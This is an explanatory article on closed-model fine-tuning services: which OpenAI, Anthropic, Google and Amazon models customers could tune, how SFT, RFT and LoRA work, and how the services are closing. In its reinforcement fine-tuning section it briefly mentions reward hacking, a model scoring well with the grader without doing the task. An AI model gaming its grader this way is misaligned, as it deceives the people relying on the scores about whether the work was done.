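# Offering fine-tuning only for models below the capability frontier

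## What is a fine-tuning service, and when is a model below the frontier?

Fine-tuning means further training a finished AI model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. This changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's, and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. To change a closed model, a customer therefore needs a fine-tuning service. The customer supplies the data, and the developer or a cloud company trains and hosts the changed model without handing over the weights.

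Since 2023 these developers have mostly let customers fine-tune their smaller or older models. They have withheld or delayed fine-tuning of their best models, or limited it to selected customers. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service altogether. Whether a case fits this description depends on what counts as "access" and "the best model", and neither has an obvious definition.

### From upload to hosted model

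The customer begins by uploading a file of examples. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each line of the file pairs a prompt with the desired answer. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sets a range of 32 to 10,000 lines for one of Anthropic's models in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. Bedrock is Amazon's platform for renting AI models. The customer then picks a base model and a training method and can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and the provider handles the rest. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists all the settings.

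Before training starts, the provider usually screens the training file. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how software checks the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the software finds too much of this content, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the attempt.

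For training, providers often use an adapter, which is a small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For example, if a weight matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to *W* the product of two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), so that the layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*x* instead of *Wx*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many as *W*. The practical advantage, according to Google's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, is that adapters let Google reuse its existing serving infrastructure. AWS describes its customized model as a separate private copy of the base model. That could mean a full second set of weights or an adapter on top of a shared set, and a customer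 can't easily tell which.

After training, the provider tests the tuned model. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and refuses to deploy it if it gives harmful answers too often; customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI grades the model in 13 categories, from harassment to self-harm instructions, and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. Neither company's list has a separate category for biological weapons or for hacking. The closest is OpenAI's "illicit" category, which covers instructions for illicit acts in general, with "how to shoplift" as its example.

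The provider hosts a model that passes at an address that only the customer can call. On Bedrock, the customer must first buy reserved computing capacity. The customer cannot take the model elsewhere and can use it only while the provider keeps it running. OpenAI, for example, will run existing tuned models only until it retires their base models.

### Five hundred support tickets

Suppose a shop's staff have labeled 500 old support tickets with the team that handled each one, such as billing, refunds or delivery. The shop wants a model to sort new tickets the same way.

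The shop could write a prompt that lists the teams, describes what each one does and perhaps includes a dozen examples. The model would read the prompt again with every ticket, and its weights would stay the same. This works as far as the shop can put its habits into words, which is often hard. If a customer writes, "You charged me for an order I cancelled on Monday," a general model might give "billing" a probability of 70 per cent and "refunds" 20 per cent, but the staff have always sent such tickets to refunds, for reasons nobody wrote down.

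With SFT the shop might keep back 100 tickets for testing and train on the other 400. Sanders (2022), in *Best practices for classifying text with fine-tuned models*, gives a plain account of the mechanism, written for GPT-3. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and when it gets the prediction wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the right token becomes more likely next time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

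loss = −Σ log *p*(next correct token | everything before it)

The loss for the cancelled order starts at −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, and falls to about 0.11 if training raises the probability of "refunds" to 90 per cent. Over 400 tickets and a few passes, the adjustments come to approximate the staff's unwritten rule, and the model then applies it to tickets it has never seen, with a one-line prompt. If there are too many passes, the model memorises the 400 tickets instead, which testing on the 100 held-back tickets can reveal. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each of the last three passes so that the customer can go back to an earlier one.

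These days the shop could often put all 500 tickets into the prompt. At 150 tokens each, they come to 75,000 tokens, and Claude 3 models accept 200,000. But the shop would pay for those 75,000 tokens every time it sorted a ticket. Training moves that cost to a one-off job, and a small job is quick. A sample record in the same OpenAI guide shows a job with ten short examples and ten passes taking about fifteen minutes.

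Real customers have done much the same thing. Keeper Tax, which sorts freelancers' transactions to find tax write-offs, saw its tuned GPT-3's accuracy rise from 85 to 93 per cent as it added around 500 examples a week, according to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021). AliciaFrame (2025), in *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry*, reports that Decagon, which builds customer-service agents, tuned the small model GPT-4o mini and got better accuracy and much faster responses. Both are success stories picked by a seller, so they show what tuning can achieve but not what customers typically get.

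SFT needs a right answer to copy. If the shop also wants the model to draft replies, reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) suits this better, because any ticket has many good replies. The model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the scores. The shop's training data also change. In Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, each example ends with a reference answer for the grader, whereas an SFT example would end with the reply to imitate.

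OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* works through a case about security questionnaires in which half the score comes from an exact match on a verdict and half from a second model that judges the explanation. The shop could copy that design, with half a point for the right team and up to half for a reply that follows its refund policy. For one ticket the model writes, say, four drafts:

- the right team and a good reply, 1.0
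- the right team, but a promise the policy forbids, 0.5
- the wrong team with a good reply, 0.5
- the wrong team and a bad reply, 0

The average is 0.5. In a common version of the algorithm, the update makes the first draft more likely in proportion to how far it scored above the average, makes the last draft less likely, and barely changes the middle two. The algorithm then moves on to the next ticket.

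RFT has limits that SFT doesn't. It can only reinforce good drafts that the model already produces, and OpenAI warns that a model with a success rate of zero will not improve. Lucky guesses also earn points, so a task with only a few possible answers gives a noisy signal, which makes SFT a better choice for simple ticket sorting. The model may also find a way to get high scores from the grader without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI has offered RFT only for a reasoning model, one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* notes that RFT builds on the same core technique that produced OpenAI's reasoning models.

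### Three ways to be below the frontier

A developer's flagship is the most capable model it offers to customers at a given date. A developer fits the pattern on that date if ordinary customers can fine-tune at least one of its closed models but not the flagship. A developer with no fine-tuning service does not fit the pattern, because it makes no distinction between its models, and that distinction is what needs explaining.

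The tunable model can be a **smaller model from the flagship's family**. When AWS began offering fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, it did not offer it for the larger Claude 3 Opus or the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS suggested using those two models to write training data for Haiku. This technique, called distillation, trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It gives the customer some of the larger model's skill on a narrow task without access to its weights.

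A model can also be below the frontier because it belongs to an older generation. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, GPT-4 was already on sale. OpenAI promised GPT-4 fine-tuning for that autumn in its announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*.

A model below the frontier can also be an **overtaken flagship**, which was the developer's best model at release and remained tunable after better ones arrived. Davinci, the largest of OpenAI's four original GPT-3 models, became one. According to the forum thread *Unable to fine tune on any model besides base models*, a customer who tried to tune a newer model in 2023 got an error message listing only Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. The reply said OpenAI was working on "safely enabling" GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

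A tunable model can be below the frontier because it is older or because it is smaller than the flagship, and the two cases suggest different causes. A delay in opening models to fine-tuning can explain why a developer offers it for an older generation, but not why it offers it for a smaller model released on the same day as the flagship. A developer that releases a new flagship every six months and opens each one to fine-tuning six months after its release will never offer fine-tuning for its current flagship, even though it eventually opens every model.

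"Capable" here describes a model's ability over a broad range of tasks before tuning. Tuning can change the ranking on a narrow task. OpenAI reported that in early tests a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo matched or beat untuned GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. This is a large part of why people pay to tune a weaker model.

### Degrees of access

Between a closed door and an open one there are a couple of intermediate states, and announcements tend to blur them.

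With restricted access, only customers the provider has invited or approved can tune the model. In the first GPT-3 fine-tuning beta, in 2021, anyone with API access could tune the three smaller models but had to apply to tune Davinci (*Fine-tuning Beta Release*, OpenAI forum). In early 2024, before AWS offered self-service fine-tuning for Claude, its specialists helped chosen customers tune the model. OpenAI has also built custom models jointly with individual customers (*Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, OpenAI).

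A preview is open more widely, but the provider still treats the service as unfinished. Google, for instance, offers reinforcement fine-tuning only through a beta version of its API, and only for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A generally available service is open to ordinary paying customers, though conditions may apply. McKay, in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*, reports that on the same day OpenAI opened SFT of the small GPT-4.1 nano to every paying customer and RFT of o4-mini only to organisations it had verified.

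Access can also differ between two customers on the same day. While OpenAI winds its service down, existing users can still start training jobs but new users cannot, and OpenAI's *How can I get started with fine-tuning?* directs each organisation to look up its own list of models. So whether customers can fine-tune a given model sometimes has no single answer. The fairest test is probably whether a new, ordinary customer could fine-tune it.

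### Below whose frontier?

The capability frontier is the level of the most capable models available from any developer at a given date. A company whose flagship is less capable than a rival's can therefore let everyone fine-tune that flagship and still be offering fine-tuning only below the frontier.

Which models to compare against depends on the explanation being tested. If a developer withholds its flagship from fine-tuning because large models cost more to host, or because it wants to sell something else, the relevant comparison is with the other models in its own catalogue. If it fears misuse, rivals' models count as well, because the risk depends on both how much harm the tuned model could do and whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

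Even within one company, the flagship may be hard to name. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini two days later. GPT-4.1 was the top model in its family, and customers could fine-tune it. But o3 was stronger at hard problems in mathematics and science, and OpenAI has supported reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) only for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI therefore fits the pattern of offering fine-tuning only below the frontier if o3 counts as its flagship, but not if GPT-4.1 does.

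The GPT-3 period has a milder form of the same ambiguity. On 14 December 2021 OpenAI opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to all API customers. The same day, OpenAI staff member luke announced in *Fine-tuning Announcement & Davinci Beta* that Davinci had been added as a beta feature and the limits on file size lifted. Customers could not fine-tune the version of Davinci that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, even though OpenAI's labellers clearly preferred the outputs of such models to those of plain GPT-3. Asked about a later version in *Fine tuning text-davinci-3*, staff replied that instruction training made a model less useful to fine-tune further. Still, a customer in 2021 could fine-tune the largest GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold, whereas ordinary customers could not fine-tune GPT-4 when it went on sale in 2023.

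## Which models has OpenAI opened to fine-tuning, and which has it held back?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and opened it to all developers that July, but the best model they could fine-tune was still Davinci, from the GPT-3 generation. On 22 August 2023 OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, one generation behind GPT-4. Over the next two years it added several more models, most of them small. Ordinary customers have never been able to fine-tune GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model, and in May 2026 OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service.

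### GPT-3.5 Turbo for everyone, GPT-4 on application

The uses OpenAI reported from a private beta of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning concerned the form of the model's answers more than their substance. Customers trained the model to always reply in one language, to write in a company's house style, or to produce text in a fixed format that other software could read. Some trained their standing instructions into the model, which let them shorten their prompts by up to 90 per cent. Training cost $2.40 for three passes through 100,000 tokens. Running the tuned model cost eight times as much per token as the ordinary one, but less than half as much as GPT-4.

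OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, and customers' fine-tuned versions stopped working the same day, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of model retirements. Those customers could retrain on GPT-3.5 Turbo or on two updated GPT-3 models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. In October 2024 OpenAI ended new training on the two updated GPT-3 models and pointed customers to GPT-4o mini.

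OpenAI had promised to open GPT-4 to fine-tuning in the autumn of 2023. On 6 November, in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), it announced an experimental access programme instead. OpenAI said early results showed that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before tuning improved it much. As quality and safety improved, developers who were already tuning GPT-3.5 would see an option in their fine-tuning console to apply for GPT-4. OpenAI gave no date for opening it to everyone else.

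The same announcement introduced GPT-4 Turbo, which was more capable and cheaper than GPT-4. Any paying developer could try it immediately in preview. The programme therefore offered a few customers fine-tuning on a model that OpenAI had just surpassed.

It is hard to say how the programme ended. The clearest evidence of it is OpenAI's April 2026 list of tuned models due for shutdown that October, which includes "ft-gpt-4". Some customers therefore did train their own versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI kept those versions running for years. The list doesn't show how many customers did so, or whether the programme ever became an ordinary service. It includes no tuned GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that OpenAI never opened that model to fine-tuning. Access to GPT-4 became less important in August 2024, when OpenAI opened the newer GPT-4o to fine-tuning.

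OpenAI gave a few organisations much deeper access through its Custom Models programme, which was also new in November 2023. Its researchers worked with each selected customer to train a version of GPT-4 for that customer's field. They could change every step of training, including the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of raw text. OpenAI aimed the programme at organisations with billions of tokens of their own data and warned that it would be "very limited (and expensive)". In April 2024 OpenAI reported that a custom model for Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, gave 83 per cent more factual responses and that lawyers preferred its output to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time.

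These figures come from OpenAI, the seller, and describe a showcase customer. Harvey's training is hardly comparable to self-service fine-tuning, in which a customer gets a short run over a file of examples and no help from OpenAI's researchers, so the figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier remark that GPT-4 gained little from tuning. The Harvey case does show that OpenAI was willing to change its best models for customers when it chose the customer and did the work itself.

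### Small models with larger siblings

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on 18 July 2024. By 29 August it was recommending the model to users of babbage-002 and davinci-002 for future fine-tuning, so fine-tuning opened at most six weeks after release. Ordinary customers had never been able to fine-tune a new OpenAI chat model so soon, and many did. Microsoft later described GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as its most popular OpenAI models for fine-tuning, with hundreds of customers.

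OpenAI also chose a small model for reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). It previewed RFT to selected partners in December 2024. One of them, Thomson Reuters, used it to improve the analysis of legal documents, according to McKay. In May 2025, OpenAI opened RFT on o4-mini to verified organisations and supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano to every paying customer.

OpenAI never offered fine-tuning for o3, the stronger model it released on the same day as o4-mini. A delay can't explain this, because o3 has stayed on sale for well over a year. Since the two models are the same age, this is the clearest case in OpenAI's record for separating the effect of size from that of age.

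OpenAI did not open every small model to fine-tuning. Its retirement lists for 2026 include six o-series reasoning models: o1, o1-pro, o3-mini, o3, o3-pro and o4-mini. The lists show a fine-tuned version of o4-mini but not of the other five, including the small o3-mini.

### GPT-5 by invitation

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 in several sizes, including GPT-5 mini and the still smaller GPT-5 nano, but never opened mini or nano to fine-tuning. Customers could reasonably have expected to tune at least nano, because OpenAI had already opened GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. When the GPT-5 models reached Microsoft's Azure, InfoQ (2025) described nano as suited to high-volume, straightforward requests "and fine-tuning".

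By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had not opened GPT-5 nano to fine-tuning, even though the model was more than a year old, was the smallest of its generation, and OpenAI had released several stronger generations since. Of everything in the record, this fits worst with a simple rule that OpenAI opens every model that is small enough or old enough.

OpenAI let some customers tune the full-sized GPT-5. In *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), which accompanied its developer conference on 6 October, OpenAI announced that reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) was generally available on o4-mini and in private beta for GPT-5. It was working with "dozens of customers" on the GPT-5 version "before wider release". The beta added the ability to train the model to call the right software tools at the right moment and to set custom criteria for the grader. Both features suit companies that build agents, programs in which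 a model carries out a task over many steps.

GPT-5 was two months old at that point, and GPT-5.1 did not come out until mid-November. So for some weeks, a few dozen customers chosen by OpenAI could tune its flagship model or one very close to it, though only through RFT. OpenAI still had not opened access more widely seven months later, when it announced that it was closing its self-service platform.

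Microsoft went further with the same service. It first listed RFT on GPT-5 as a private preview in two regions, one in the United States and one in Sweden. On 30 May 2026 it moved the service to what it called "gated" general availability (Microsoft, 2026), which gave admitted customers the compliance guarantees and service commitments that companies want before they rely on a product.

The "general availability" label is confusing because access to GPT-5 fine-tuning was as restricted as before. Microsoft's documentation describes access as "by invitation only" and tells interested customers to contact their account team. GPT-5 was also no longer new, and OpenAI was already recommending GPT-5.5 to customers whose older models it was retiring.

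### How OpenAI is closing the service

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's customers had few models left to fine-tune. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer listed only the GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. The newest of these was about a year old. OpenAI had announced on 22 April that it would retire o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano in October. Another participant called o4-mini's retirement date the first sign that fine-tuning was "doomed".

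The closure itself came on 7 May 2026. A customer quoted OpenAI's email in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*: the company was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". OpenAI set out three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
- From 2 July 2026, the same applied to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
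- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job.

If offering fine-tuning means letting new, ordinary customers tune a model, OpenAI stopped offering it on 7 May 2026. Until then, those customers could tune models below its frontier.

OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning contrasts with its prediction in April 2024 that the "vast majority of organizations" would develop customised models in future, and that most could get good results quickly from the self-service platform. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would also close Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, and Evals, its platform for testing models, with both scheduled to shut down on 30 November. The closure of fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to a wider reduction in developer products, so it isn't safe to treat it as a judgement about fine-tuning alone.

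The notice covers only "self-serve" fine-tuning. OpenAI could in principle still train models for individual customers, as it did for Harvey. The notice doesn't mention that possibility or the private beta for GPT-5.

OpenAI promised that models already tuned would keep running until it deprecated their base models. This caused some worry because OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, even while the model still works. Read literally, the promise would let OpenAI switch off a tuned model on the day of the announcement. In practice, OpenAI shuts down tuned models on the same schedule as their base models.

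OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the last day for fine-tuned versions of six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Reinforcement fine-tuning also ended for ordinary customers that day, because o4-mini was the only model on which they could use it. The platform will formally accept jobs until January, but it no longer has a publicly available model for that method.

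On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their tuned versions, from the API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy commits it to at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI gave three months' notice and no reason, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out. The article also noted that customers now have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on.

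Suppose the shop that trained a model to sort its support tickets used GPT-4.1 mini. It kept its access in May because it was an existing customer, but kept it in July only if it had sent the tuned model at least one request since early May. If the shop's staff change how they route refunds, it can still train a new version on 5 January 2027, the last day before the cut-off, but OpenAI will switch that version off nine days later.

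If the shop had chosen GPT-4.1 nano to save money, it would have lost its model in October 2026. OpenAI recommended replacing that model with an untuned GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI has since scheduled for shutdown on 1 April 2027. The shop would have had to rewrite its prompts for a model that would be available for less than six months.

### Later dates at Microsoft

Customers who tuned the same models through Microsoft can use them for longer. Microsoft sets its own retirement schedule for OpenAI models on Azure. It ends training first and only later retires the models that customers have already tuned.

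OpenAI's and Microsoft's schedules began to diverge visibly in February 2026. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, announced for Microsoft that existing customers could keep fine-tuning both models until at least the end of September. New customers could qualify by starting to fine-tune either model by 31 March. He added that from April Microsoft would be the only company to offer fine-tuning of either one. This implies that OpenAI was about to stop accepting training jobs for GPT-4o, more than a month before it announced that it would close the whole service. The customer's count in May, which did not include GPT-4o, also suggests this.

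The companies also moved in opposite directions on RFT. On 16 April 2026, Microsoft extended o4-mini training to more than 13 regions, at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). Six days later, OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini from its own API. Microsoft's documentation still listed RFT on o4-mini as generally available after Microsoft had begun offering RFT on GPT-5 by invitation. So a new customer whom OpenAI turned away in May could still fine-tune o4-mini on Azure.

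For models that customers have already tuned, the end dates are as follows.

| Tuned model | Stops at OpenAI | Stops at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | One year after training ends (February 2026 schedule) |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

The dates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini come from a later schedule, in which Microsoft also keeps training open until at least 14 April 2027. In February, Microsoft had promised to run tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training ended. The later schedule leaves six months if training ends on 14 April, so Microsoft may have become less generous too. Even so, a tuned GPT-4.1 will run on Azure for nine months after OpenAI switches off its own.

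Customers can't take a tuned model with them, so Microsoft advised OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and train again. That is easy enough for a shop that has kept its 500 labelled tickets, although it would have to test the new model from scratch.

### GPT-6, and GPT-5 after December

OpenAI has shown no sign of reopening fine-tuning for its newest models. As of mid-November 2026, it recommends replacing the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, including tuned versions, with a single untuned model, GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), published on 2 October, covers how to choose a model, write clear assignments, define the output and adjust "skills", but its table of contents has no entry for fine-tuning. The guide's advice on how to "tune" reasoning effort is about choosing how much the model reasons before it answers, which does not change the weights.

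OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, and under its general rule, the versions that beta customers fine-tuned should be shut down too. In some cases, though, a customer can arrange dedicated computing capacity through OpenAI's sales team and keep using a model after its shutdown date. The GPT-5 beta customers, whom OpenAI picked and worked with closely, seem more likely than most to get such an arrangement, but OpenAI hasn't announced one.

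OpenAI's December date doesn't apply to Microsoft, whose policy is to keep fine-tuning available for a model at least until that model is retired from Azure. If GPT-5 stays on Azure into 2027, Microsoft's invited customers could still be fine-tuning it after OpenAI has removed it from its own API.

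## What have Anthropic, Google and Amazon opened and held back?

Anthropic, Google and Amazon have also mostly opened their smaller models to fine-tuning, but to very different extents. Anthropic offered fine-tuning for one small model in one of Amazon's data-centre regions, and that offer has ended. Google still runs a fine-tuning service, and its newest tunable model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is recent. Amazon let customers fine-tune every size of its first Nova models except the largest, and in December 2026 it released the weights of a newer model for anyone to download.

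### One Claude model, in Oregon

Customers first got access to Claude fine-tuning by working with Amazon's specialists. AWS announced a custom-model programme for Claude that would start in the first quarter of 2024, and said that tuning Claude for complex tasks required deep expertise. The AWS Generative AI Innovation Center, which builds AI projects with customers, would help each customer define the task, decide how to measure success and train on the customer's own data. Anthropic's scientists would help align the tuned model, which the customer would then use privately through Bedrock.

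The announcement referred to Claude models in general and did not limit the programme to small ones, so AWS and Anthropic could have trained a flagship Claude model for some customers, much as OpenAI trained GPT-4 for Harvey.

AWS introduced self-service fine-tuning of Claude on 10 July 2024, as a preview limited to Claude 3 Haiku. Customers had to request access through their AWS account team or a support ticket, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*. AWS made the service generally available on 1 November, and its notice, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. At both stages, AWS ran the training only in its Oregon region. At launch, the service accepted only text, and each training example had to stay under 32,000 tokens, far below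 the model's usual limit.

Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) presented the service mainly as a way to save money. A tuned Haiku could do some of the work customers were using the larger Sonnet or Opus for, and it would answer faster. In Anthropic's own test, which involved moderating comments on internet forums, tuning raised Haiku's accuracy from 81.5 to 99.6 per cent and cut the tokens per query by 85 per cent. Like ticket sorting, comment moderation suits fine-tuning especially well, so the result is a poor guide to how much tuning helps with harder work.

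Anthropic's customer example was SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company. It had trained a custom Claude model for its support staff and reported 73 per cent more positive feedback on their responses. Anthropic published that result on the day the preview opened, so SK Telecom must have trained its model earlier, perhaps through the custom-model programme.

Anthropic also claimed that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but gave no test results for this in the announcement.

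### The Claude models that never followed

In late 2024, when Amazon announced that it was investing a further $4 billion in Anthropic, it said AWS customers would get early access to fine-tuning on new Claude models. For each new model, they would be the only customers with that option "for a period of time". Anthropic seemed to be planning to open more Claude models to fine-tuning, one after another, first on AWS and then elsewhere.

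Anthropic went on to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and several later models, but it does not seem to have opened any of them to fine-tuning. On 30 July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model that AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed as tunable.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the direct successor to the model that Anthropic had opened, is the most telling absence from the July list. It would have been the obvious next model to open if Anthropic had been willing to open its small models and unwilling to open only its large ones. AWS was evidently slow to remove retired models, since the list still included four of Meta's Llama models that it had shut down on 7 July. This makes it less likely that AWS had listed Claude 3.5 Haiku as tunable and then removed it after its scheduled retirement on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's decision not to open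 GPT-5 nano is a close parallel.

Because of the same slowness, the July list can't show that customers could still tune Claude 3 Haiku, and they almost certainly couldn't. AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on models in its "Legacy" state, which begins at least six months before a model is retired. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku became Legacy in Oregon on 10 March 2026 and reached end of life there on 10 September. By that rule, ordinary customers could start tuning jobs on a Claude model for about sixteen months, from November 2024 to March 2026.

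Suppose the ticket-sorting shop had tuned Claude 3 Haiku in February 2026 and bought reserved capacity to run it. From March it could not have retrained the model when its staff changed their habits, or bought more capacity. AWS warned Legacy customers to expect higher prices, set by Anthropic, from 10 June. The shop's requests would have failed from 10 September unless it had a private arrangement with Anthropic.

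Untuned Claude 3 Haiku remained available slightly longer in a few places, including Seoul, Mumbai and São Paulo. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* dates the last of these shutdowns, in Canada, to 27 November 2026. The later shutdowns did not affect fine-tuning, which AWS had offered only in Oregon.

Ordinary customers can no longer fine-tune any Claude model, unless AWS has added a newer one since the end of July. Anthropic followed the pattern of offering fine-tuning only below its flagship until the Haiku service closed. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers two months later.

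### Google's cloud service

Google let cloud customers fine-tune PaLM 2, its main language model in 2023, and then Gemini 1.0 Pro, the middle of three sizes in the first Gemini family. It seems never to have offered ordinary customers fine-tuning for the largest, Gemini Ultra. It later offered fine-tuning for some larger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

Google used to offer fine-tuning through both the Gemini API, which is aimed at individual developers and small teams, and its cloud platform, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). In 2025 it retired the last tunable model in the Gemini API, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and kept fine-tuning only on the cloud platform.

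Customers of the cloud service had trouble when Google moved to the Gemini 3 generation. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer wrote that their production service ran on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026. The obvious replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still a preview. The customer could not find any Gemini 3 model open to supervised fine-tuning and asked for a rough timeline. By 29 April, seven weeks before the shutdown, the thread had four likes and no answer.

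This customer was worse off than someone using an untuned model, who can switch to a newer one by changing a line of code. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained on. The customer could keep the training data, but it was of no use until Google opened a new model to fine-tuning.

In June, Dev_Team1 asked Google in *Allowlist request* to add their project to an allowlist, a list of approved customers, for SFT of the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They were building a real-time interview tool and had improved it as far as they could with prompts. They could run the model, but the tuning menu listed only Gemini 2.5 models. The reply referred them to a sales representative or another forum and didn't confirm that an allowlist existed, so the claim that Google was restricting access rests on the customer's understanding.

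By the end of July, Google had opened at least one Gemini 3 model more widely. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* trains Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no mention of an invitation. The guide recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, so the shop's 500 tickets would be enough to start. All of its samples use models from Flash, Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and some still use Gemini 2.0 Flash.

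Google Cloud's August list for RFT contained only these two models, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. A customer can train one of them with SFT and then continue with RFT. The shop, for example, could first teach the model its ticket categories and then reward good replies to its customers. A customer can also train the model at either of two settings for how much it reasons before answering.

From Gemini 3 onwards, Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for each request to a tuned version, a far smaller markup than OpenAI's on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Tuning can still save money if it lets the customer cut more than a third of the tokens from each request or switch to a smaller model.

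Gemini 3.1 Pro was not on the August list for RFT. To move to the new generation, the customer with the tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro has to either tune a Flash model or use the newer Pro model without tuning. Choosing Flash wouldn't necessarily lower quality, since a newer Flash model may well beat an older Pro model at the customer's task. But Google opened Pro models to tuning in earlier generations, and it began the Gemini 3 generation with its smaller models.

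Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, and at first restricted who could use it. The August list predates the announcement, so it can't show whether anyone can fine-tune the model, but Google is unlikely to have allowed fine-tuning before ordinary use. Among the developers of the strongest closed models, Google is the only one known to have kept fine-tuning open to new customers. The best model it is known to offer them for fine-tuning is Gemini 3.5 Flash.

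### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon sells other companies' models through AWS and also develops its own. Its first Nova family had four sizes for text: Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier. It released Premier, the largest, on 30 April 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks*, 2025). Customers could use Premier as a teacher for smaller models through distillation, but AWS does not appear to have let them train Premier itself.

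AWS let customers train the three smaller sizes, Micro, Lite and Pro, in considerable depth. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* described options ranging from further pre-training on raw text to SFT and alignment. SageMaker is AWS's platform for customers who want to control the training of their own models. AWS's *Fine-tuning Amazon Nova models using SageMaker training jobs* lists direct preference optimisation (DPO) as one of the methods. In DPO, each example holds a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

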